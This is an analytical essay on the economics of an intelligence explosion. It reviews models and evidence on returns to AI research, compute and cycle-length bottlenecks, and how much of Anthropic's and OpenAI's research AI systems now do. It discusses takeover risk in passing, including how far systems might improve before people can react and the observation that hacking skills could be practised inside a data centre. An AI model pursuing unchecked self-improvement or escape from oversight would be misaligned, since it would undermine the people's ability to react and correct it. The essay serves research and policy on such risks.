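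The λ of 1.40 in this calculation is odd, since λ should be at most 1. Jones introduced it to allow for duplicated effort, but at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. The data are too thin to estimate λ and β separately, though they may still give a fair idea of their ratio. But the speed of an explosion depends on the difference between them as well as the ratio. With the same *r*, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times faster if λ is 1, and nearly four years if λ is 0.5.

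The starting point, a first doubling of 4.5 months, errs in the other direction because it reflects what mostly human researchers have achieved with growing amounts of compute. If millions of AI researchers cut it to six weeks, every later time in the calculation would shrink to a third. The figure of a year and a half is therefore a weak forecast. But the calculation does show that an *r* only moderately above 1 is enough to compress years of progress into months if it stays there for eight or nine doublings.

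Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent route to an explosion is consistent with the existing evidence. They want governments to prepare for one and find ways to slow or steer it. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, because outsiders can't estimate *r* properly without those figures.

### Thorstad's objections

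In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He denies that its intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until machines were as far above people as people are above mice. He argues that this prediction is extraordinary and that nobody has supplied the extraordinary evidence it requires.

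His best illustration that accelerating growth may level off is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model, fitted to growth of this kind, predicted an infinite population by 2026. That year is now almost over, and there are a little more than eight billion people.

One commenter on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that condenses Thorstad's paper, replied that the world economy's growth has accelerated over the very long run, so a further acceleration would continue a robust pattern. But population growth was a large part of that pattern, which weakens the reply. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people, until growing wealth stopped leading to larger families. AI might be different because automated researchers would restore the link between better technology and more minds, and companies could copy them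 without waiting for people to have children.

Another commenter asked why the growth would have to last long. Thorstad answered that a short burst would produce something like the population growth of the last two centuries, which was impressive but hardly a complete break in history. This is a fair defence of his thesis, which concerns a singularity, but a takeover may require less. It depends on how far ahead the leading system gets and whether people can respond in time, and a burst that ended after a hundredfold improvement might be enough. *Rebooting the Singularity*, which Tom Davidson co-wrote in reply to recent sceptics, similarly separates a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much harder to refute.

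Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, so that the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. His main example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists. Chipmakers kept up Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but by the end they needed eighteen times as much research to sustain the same rate of progress. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same problem, because good ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking for them.

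Ideas do get harder to find, but Jones's equation already includes this effect as β, and an explosion requires only that research effort grow fast enough to make up for it. The chip figures make an explosion look more plausible. Chip density doubled every two years, or about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew eighteenfold, which is just over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an *r* of about 5, even though research productivity was collapsing. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI.

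This doesn't mean that *r* is 5 for AI software. The effort in the chip figures includes spending on equipment as well as researchers, and *Estimating Idea Production* warns that dividing growth rates in this way probably overstated the returns in chess by a good deal. Returns also look much lower in drug discovery. But we can't conclude much from an eighteenfold fall in productivity without knowing how much the technology improved in the meantime, and Thorstad's argument leaves that out.

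His next objection is that hardware growth has produced less than proportional gains in intelligence. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a review of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, which found that exponential increases in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance.

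Ord's answer is convincing for chess and Go, where researchers measure skill in Elo points, a logarithmic scale. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning, and neither description is more correct. The answer is less convincing for weather forecasting, where people care about the size of the error in degrees or millimetres. It also weakens claims that AI is improving exponentially, since those depend on the choice of scale too.

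A commenter on the forum post gave a different reply: one can argue for the explosion from the falling price of a year of research work, without measuring intelligence. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company gets twice as many AI researchers for its money, even if none of them is more intelligent. Thorstad's objection applies to the expectation that each new system will be proportionally smarter, but not to this argument.

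He is more successful against Bostrom. One of Bostrom's models assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to a system's intelligence, and it produces a curve that reaches infinity after 18 months. This assumption amounts to setting β to zero in Jones's equation, as if ideas never became harder to find. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of β average about 1. That rules out Bostrom's timetable but not his general conclusion, because acceleration requires only that β be smaller than λ.

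Thorstad's most durable point was a reply to another philosopher, David Chalmers, who had argued that a small increase in the ability to design machines leads to a large improvement in the machines. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who was somewhat better at designing machines than an average person and designed a computer. Thorstad answered that this is a single data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Estimates of *r* are much better evidence than one anecdote, but they too come from a single period of history. Ord, who takes the possibility of an explosion seriously, agrees that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm one nor rule it out. Chan and colleagues' argument requires *r* to stay above 1 while software improves several hundredfold on the same chips, and nobody has yet observed AI software improving that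 far without more chips.

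## Computing power, human-only tasks and the length of each cycle

Even if *r* stayed above 1, an intelligence explosion might not follow. The calculation in which progress becomes ten times faster within a year and a half assumes that extra AI researchers are useful however few chips they have for testing ideas, that no part of the work needs a person, and that each improvement immediately helps with the next. It leaves open whether a system that gets better at AI research also gets better at anything else.

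### Compute for experiments

AI research takes chips as well as thought, because a new training method has to be tested by training a model with it. If the number of chips is fixed, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers leaves each with a thousandth as much compute for experiments. They can make up for some of the shortage by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones, but nobody knows how much.

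Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. When researchers' wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use about 2 per cent more compute per researcher if σ is 2, and about half a per cent more if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, it will use the same amount of compute per researcher as before, because the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

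Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, build this into Jones's equation. In place of research labour *L*, they use research effort *F*, which combines labour with the compute available for experiments, *K*:

*F* = [γ × *K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × *L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ). The table shows how much research effort grows as more researchers share the same compute, if both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

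| Researchers | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

At σ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers achieve only twice as much, because they are all waiting for experiments. Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort. Once effort stops growing, progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. But then a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and the usual condition applies, which is that *r* must exceed 1.

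A σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but a large burst could still happen. At σ = 0.9, the ceiling in this example is 512 times the original effort, and a company could make a great deal of progress before reaching it.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from figures on wages, staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages in this period, and they measured how much more of it the companies used per employee in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

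Their second estimate uses the number of experiments instead of raw compute, and assumes that a useful experiment has to be close in size to the largest current training runs. As those runs have grown, the price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, yet companies have spent a growing share of their money on compute. That suggests researchers can't do without the experiments. This gives a σ of −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more experiments.

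The two estimates differ mainly over whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. If experiments a thousandth of the full size are good enough, a company can run a thousand times as many. But a fixed thousandfold saving raises the limit on progress only once. To keep progress accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Some ideas are hard to judge this way. For example, small tests would have understated the value of the transformer.

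The data can't settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption itself keeps the number of full-size experiments constant, and they admit that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate uses better data. But allowing for the size of training runs changed the result completely, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

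### Tasks that AI can't do

Jones's equation also treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough weak ones can replace any strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the equation were right, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible. The paper replaces the single pool of labour with a range of research tasks, some that AI can do and others that only people can do.

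AI can then improve in capability, which Tadepalli defines as the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, the amount of work a given quantity of compute produces on those tasks. He counts doing an already automated task better as efficiency, because he treats one excellent attempt as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones.

Suppose AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and becomes so efficient that it does them with almost no resources. The human researchers all move to the remaining 10 per cent, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much attention. If research needs every task in fixed proportion, total effort can rise at most tenfold. Tadepalli's central assumption is that tasks can partly substitute for one another, with an elasticity of 0.61, which raises the ceiling to about 370 times. Only greater AI capability can raise that ceiling further.

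Greater capability alone is not enough either. If AI learns to do 99 per cent of the tasks but still needs as much computing power to run, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work. Total research effort can't exceed that of the human researchers plus the AI researchers the chips can support. A workforce of fixed size makes slower progress as ideas get harder to find, whether it consists of people or machines. An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough to offset diminishing returns, and whichever improves more slowly determines the pace.

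Tadepalli calculates a return for each. The efficiency return is *r* calculated from the cost of running AI systems instead of the cost of training them. He estimates that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. He bases this mainly on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. The number of staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Since these rates are nearly equal, the efficiency return is close to 1.

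Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon calculated by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he credits 46 per cent of this growth to better software. He infers from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI do about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

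| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Simulated cases above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both, so an explosion | – | – | 49% |

The last column comes from 200,000 simulated cases, in which Tadepalli varied the inputs within the ranges that published evidence allows. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. A more robust result is that the efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 per cent of cases. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, so better data on this rate would narrow the range more than anything else.

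I would give the capability return less weight than its size suggests, because it assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Choosing a promising research direction may take an expert only an afternoon and still be among the last things AI learns to do well. METR's 96 tasks are also a small sample for estimating how work is distributed across a research laboratory.

Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so his two conditions apply in addition to Whitfill and Wu's. If experiments had to grow with the largest models, the explosion would stall even if both of his returns were above 1. The model also excludes some faster routes, because AI never automates every task and a system with better research judgement than any person counts only as a more efficient worker.

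Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate the current strength of the whole self-improvement loop. By their rough calculation, AI progress would begin to sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. On these figures, the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but the gain per point has been growing.

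### Better chips and more of them

The fixed stock of chips is a short-run assumption. Over a longer period, AI could also help design better chips and earn the money to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field speeds up research in others. Better software produces more AI researchers, some of whom work on hardware. Better hardware runs more AI, and the extra output pays for further research and more chips. A field whose returns are too low to accelerate alone can still accelerate because of these links. In one simulation, automating all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

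In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and that automating 8 per cent would double the economy's long-run growth rate. They also estimate that automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods. This fits the high estimates of *r* for chips.

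The 13 per cent figure assumes an elasticity of substitution between tasks of exactly 1, which means that tasks only people can do never become a bottleneck. With an elasticity below 1, each additional AI worker contributes less, and growth tails off unless AI keeps taking over new tasks quickly enough. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, and present their result as showing that an explosion is possible. They add that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to change dramatically.

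More hardware could keep a software explosion going after it ran short of compute, but Chan and colleagues note that new chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. An explosion that needed new chip factories and power stations would therefore give people more time. It would also give them more warning, because a company would have trouble hiding those facilities, whereas it can improve its software without outsiders noticing.

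### How short a cycle can get

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, as if a slightly better AI system immediately began producing slightly better research. But somebody has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can help develop the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the "generation time", and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that economists' models have neglected it.

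The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who also devised Solomonoff induction, supplied a simple example in 1985. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI researchers took over the work of making computers faster, and ran on the computers they improved. After the first doubling they would think twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together would take

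2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

and at the end of the fourth year the computers would be infinitely fast. The example ignores diminishing returns, and even so it works only because the cycles shrink towards nothing. Suppose instead that no cycle can take less than three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months as before. Every later one also takes three months, which makes four doublings, or a sixteenfold improvement, each year.

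| Improvement in speed | Time with no minimum | Time with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2 years | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 3 years 9 months | 3 years 9 months |
| About 1,000-fold | just under 4 years | 5 years 3 months |
| About 1,000,000-fold | just under 4 years | 7 years 9 months |
| Infinite | 4 years | never |

Ord proves that this holds generally. Each cycle adds only a finite amount, so for growth to reach infinity by some date, infinitely many cycles must finish before then. The cycles therefore have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. If the first took a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, they would shrink too slowly. A thousand cycles would take about seven and a half years, but there would be no date by which all the cycles had finished.

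A minimum cycle length rules out infinite growth, but it doesn't limit how much a system gains in each cycle. If the gain itself grew, a system's ability could go from 2 to 4, then to 16, 256 and 65,536, in a year of three-month cycles. Only diminishing returns, or a shortage of compute or data, could prevent this. Ord thinks a constant proportional gain in each cycle is quite plausible. In that case progress would speed up while cycles got shorter, continue at a faster but steady exponential rate once they reached their minimum length, and eventually level off.

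Three months is a realistic figure for today's largest cycles, since Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take that long or longer. Developers can shorten the cycle by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run, or by using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training. But a company that uses its efficiency gains to shorten the run can't also use them to train a much better model. Some cycles are already far shorter. An AI agent can take seconds to rewrite the software that controls a model's tools and instructions, though Ord doubts that this could achieve much while the model itself stayed the same. At the other extreme, a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology might take decades to develop.

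A larger workforce does not necessarily shorten these cycles. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process several times. In Jones's equation, by contrast, progress can be arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) proposes a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. This limit rises as the tools for dividing and coordinating their work improve.

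If those tools improve as fast as the AI workforce grows, nothing changes. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they only keep up with the technology, automation may make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can read each other's logs. Trammell expects a large but one-time gain from this. He suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when additional agents start repeating each other's work. This experiment is a good idea because it would cost little relative to the importance of the result.

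*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which models many rounds of research, also finds that the length of the development cycle becomes the limit once research is fast enough. In its model, if companies share improvements, the industry as a whole can accelerate itself even when no single company could, which bears on whether one company could pull ahead.

None of this makes rapid progress safe. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers. A law that took two years to draft and pass would arrive after twenty years' worth of change. The risk of a takeover depends much more on how far systems improve before people can react than on whether growth could ever become infinite, and a thousandfold improvement in a little over five years would still be fast.

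### Skills that need practice in the world

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI that improved itself inside a data centre would still be mediocre at most things other than AI research. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. AIs doing research in isolation would keep raising their successors' test scores, but the scores would no longer reflect what the systems could do outside the data centre.

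Reed argues that nobody gets good at something without practising it, and that AI companies lack the material their systems would need to practise most jobs. Programming is an exception because the internet is full of code, which is both the work itself and a record of it. No similar archive covers every step of raising money for a company or negotiating with an armed group. Most of what exists is commentary and advice, and training on it is like learning chess from articles without ever seeing a game. In Reed's view, more efficient learning wouldn't help, because a system that needs a thousandth of the data still needs some.

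He also describes how companies currently add skills to models. An engineer may spend a week building a practice environment that fixes a single failure. AI could automate the engineer too and build thousands of environments a day, so this is a smaller obstacle than it looks. Reed argues more convincingly that the automated engineers couldn't check whether their environments were any good. He notes that maintainers of the software used in SWE-bench, a programming test, would reject almost half of the AI-written solutions that automatic graders accept. If graders make that many mistakes in programming, where checking is relatively easy, a simulated election campaign is unlikely to teach a system how to win a real one.

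Simulation has a deeper problem in markets and politics, where success depends on what millions of people want. Reed thinks much of this information doesn't exist until people choose, so even an extremely intelligent simulator couldn't produce it in advance. That seems right for a new product unlike anything its buyers have seen. The argument is less convincing for physics or engineering, where the relevant facts don't depend on anyone's preferences and simulators are often good.

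The most important objection to Reed's argument is that a system needn't know everything before it leaves the data centre if it can learn quickly afterwards. Reed replies that researchers couldn't develop an excellent learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. But human brains evolved for foraging, and people still learned to design rockets. A system can practise mathematics, programming, games and simulated physics inside a data centre. These may be varied enough to produce a learner that can handle unfamiliar work, but that is an open question. Reed acknowledges that parts of his case are guesswork.

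Some people who take an explosion seriously support his narrower point. Cunningham and colleagues show that narrow capabilities, such as finding more efficient algorithms, could accelerate without the broad ones that most of the economy needs. Ord similarly observes that even with unlimited compute, performance might level off on tasks where a computer can't check the answers.

If Reed is right, AI systems would acquire most skills only as fast as businesses, hospitals and governments deploy them, and rivals and regulators would see it happening. He doesn't think this makes superintelligence impossible, and he doubts that the world will look remotely normal in 50 years. But he suggests that policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do internally. That conclusion seems premature, because systems could practise some skills extensively inside a data centre. These include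 hacking, since a computer can check whether an attempt to break into another computer has succeeded.

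## How much AI research AI systems now do

Most estimates of how fast an intelligence explosion could go start from full automation, the point when AI does all the research that improves AI. No company has reached that point, but Anthropic and OpenAI have begun publishing figures on how much of their research AI already does. Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI systems speed up AI development.

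People can easily confuse AI's share of coding with its share of research work or with the pace of AI progress. At Anthropic, AI now writes over 90 per cent of the code and leads about a quarter of research and development, while the pace of progress has roughly doubled.

### From code to pace

AI's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic later reported in a securities filing that Claude's share was above 90 per cent in September. Engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Infobae's article on the filing, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026).

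This does not mean that Anthropic's models are improving 45 times as fast. AI systems may use more lines than a person would for the same function, and when code is easy to produce, people tend to build things they would once have skipped. Partly for this reason, an October 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, included a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90 per cent of the code.

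Even if every line were useful, other work would limit the gain. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI can do 90 days' worth of it. If those 90 days of work become instant and the rest cannot be sped up, the project takes ten days. The whole goes at most ten times faster, however good the AI becomes at its part. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, then

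overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part goes five times faster | If it becomes instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 99% | 4.8 | 100 |

The shares in the table are shares of working time, so a company whose AI writes 90 per cent of its code doesn't necessarily belong in the 90 per cent row. If engineers used to spend half their time writing code, making that work instant would only double their speed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the bottleneck at Anthropic is now the people who review the code. The maximum speedup rises when AI learns to do some of the remaining work, or when other tasks can partly substitute for that work, as in Tadepalli's model of human-only tasks.

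Faster researchers still need chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this formula, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of progress (2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5). In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that doubling the pace would take a fivefold speed-up, and says that a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project implies about eightfold. Anthropic's own estimate was roughly ten times the fourfold gain it had observed, or about fortyfold, which Redwood considers much too high. Because these estimates differ so widely, even a company that knew exactly how much faster its staff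 worked could not confidently say how much faster its models were improving.

### Tasks that agents complete

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August. Chan and colleagues put the figure for March at 1 per cent, and describe this as work that AI completed autonomously with only high-level human supervision. This is a stricter measure than counting code, because it covers whole pieces of work. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may overlook the same faults as Claude. Some of the increase may also have come from staff deciding to trust Claude with more work. Claude's share of the work may not match its share of the value, since one good decision about what to study can matter more than weeks of routine experiments.

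OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each person at work. Until June, agents had worked fewer total workdays than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds as much to them as one that solves the problem in the same time.

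Other evidence in the September report comes closer to measuring results. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025, though they also had much more compute. They posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, and several teams noticed that fewer people came to their office hours. One of those teams stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. The drop in requests for help is modest but fairly good evidence, because people had no reason to stop asking colleagues unless they were getting help elsewhere.

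OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". That claim is compatible with the interventions only because OpenAI defines the term as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

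The classifier could not always tell whether a task had succeeded, and OpenAI left the uncertain cases out. Suppose it could judge 60 tasks out of 100 and rated 30 of those successful. The reported rate would be 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent, depending on how many of the other 40 succeeded. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over. If they choose easy ones, the success rate overstates the agents' ability, and if they hand over harder ones as models improve, it understates the improvement.

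OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, *The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour tasks without help, twice the rate in March. The median researcher's daily use had reached $2,400. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (TechRadar, 2026) describes how greatly the results varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

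That weakness matters for the feedback loop because code that runs models more efficiently lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which is how better software adds labour in Jones's equation. Watching a training run saves people time but doesn't directly make the next system better. The 46 per cent is also a success rate on tasks in one range of lengths, so it can't go into the table above as a share of all research.

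People still do most of the planning. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of it, although every category had grown since January. The amount of output is a poor measure of planning, since a decision to abandon a project can take only one sentence. But OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

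### Choosing the right experiment

AI researchers call the ability to tell which experiments are worth running "research taste". Someone with good taste needs fewer experiments, so an AI system with good taste would partly make up for a shortage of chips. Anthropic tested a small part of this ability by comparing Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web, Claude's score rose from 51 per cent in November 2025 to 64 per cent in April 2026. Each test began partway through a project a person had chosen, so it didn't cover deciding which project to start.

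Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) is a more demanding test, made up of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model taking the test designs experiments, has a fixed coding agent run them, and draws conclusions from the results. This separates research judgement from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard.

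The result is impressive because the model had to beat the best expert on each task, rather than an average one. In Greenblatt's formula, making every experiment 2.3 times as informative is equivalent to having 2.3 times the compute, which would speed up software progress by about 45 per cent (2.3^0.45 ≈ 1.45). Jaffe and Sherburn also found that models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and this trend may matter more. A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would require AI researchers to keep learning more from each experiment, and the trend is early evidence that they can. But eight tasks are a small sample, and somebody had already chosen what to investigate in each one.

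In August 2026, Sayash Kapoor, who defends the view of AI as normal technology, co-led a test with a less favourable result. His team's "shadow evaluations" used two research questions from unpublished papers, so the model could not have read the answers. The model had six days and $3,000 of API credit, and both attempts were rejected. The test covered more of a researcher's job than TasteVal did, since the work had to persuade someone it was worth publishing.

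Two failures are weak evidence about the success rate. A system that succeeded half the time would fail both times in a quarter of such tests, and one that succeeded three times in four would do so in about one in sixteen. The budget was also small by an AI company's standards, at $500 a day, or about a fifth of what the median OpenAI researcher was using by October. The test used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models soon surpassed, and a few months make a large difference if research taste improves as fast as Jaffe and Sherburn found. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system that did get a paper through peer review, but at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at a main conference.

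The two studies are compatible, because an AI system can be better than experts at choosing the next experiment for a well-defined problem and still fail to turn an open question into finished research. Companies give their agents many well-defined problems, so they can gain a lot from AI before it can do a researcher's whole job.

### How much faster progress has become

The best outside evidence on the pace of AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. The team studied internal test results for released and unreleased models, reviewed data on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

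Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR based this on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress. The estimate also applies only to well-specified tasks, where AI systems have always improved fastest.

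Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep it from other AI developers. METR's conclusions are still better evidence than a company's own announcement, but outsiders can't check them properly.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Tadepalli objects that this estimate leaves out the compute Anthropic uses for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, the company has good reason to buy them more chips to test their ideas, and some of the extra progress then comes from the chips. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share below half. METR's main estimate is that the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate. If we apply these shares to the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old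 rate using METR's figure, and to less than 1.45 times using Tadepalli's.

Tadepalli's way of counting is the right one for predicting what would happen with a fixed stock of chips. One could still give AI the credit, since Anthropic had more use for the chips because of it.

Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that its index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared at roughly the same time, so a new method can apparently also nearly double the pace of progress.

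*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold for dramatic acceleration in Anthropic's safety policy. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

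In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. The error bars are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a policy that depends on the difference gives the company a lot of room for interpretation.

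Employee surveys cannot replace measurements of the pace of AI research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

### What would show the loop speeding itself up

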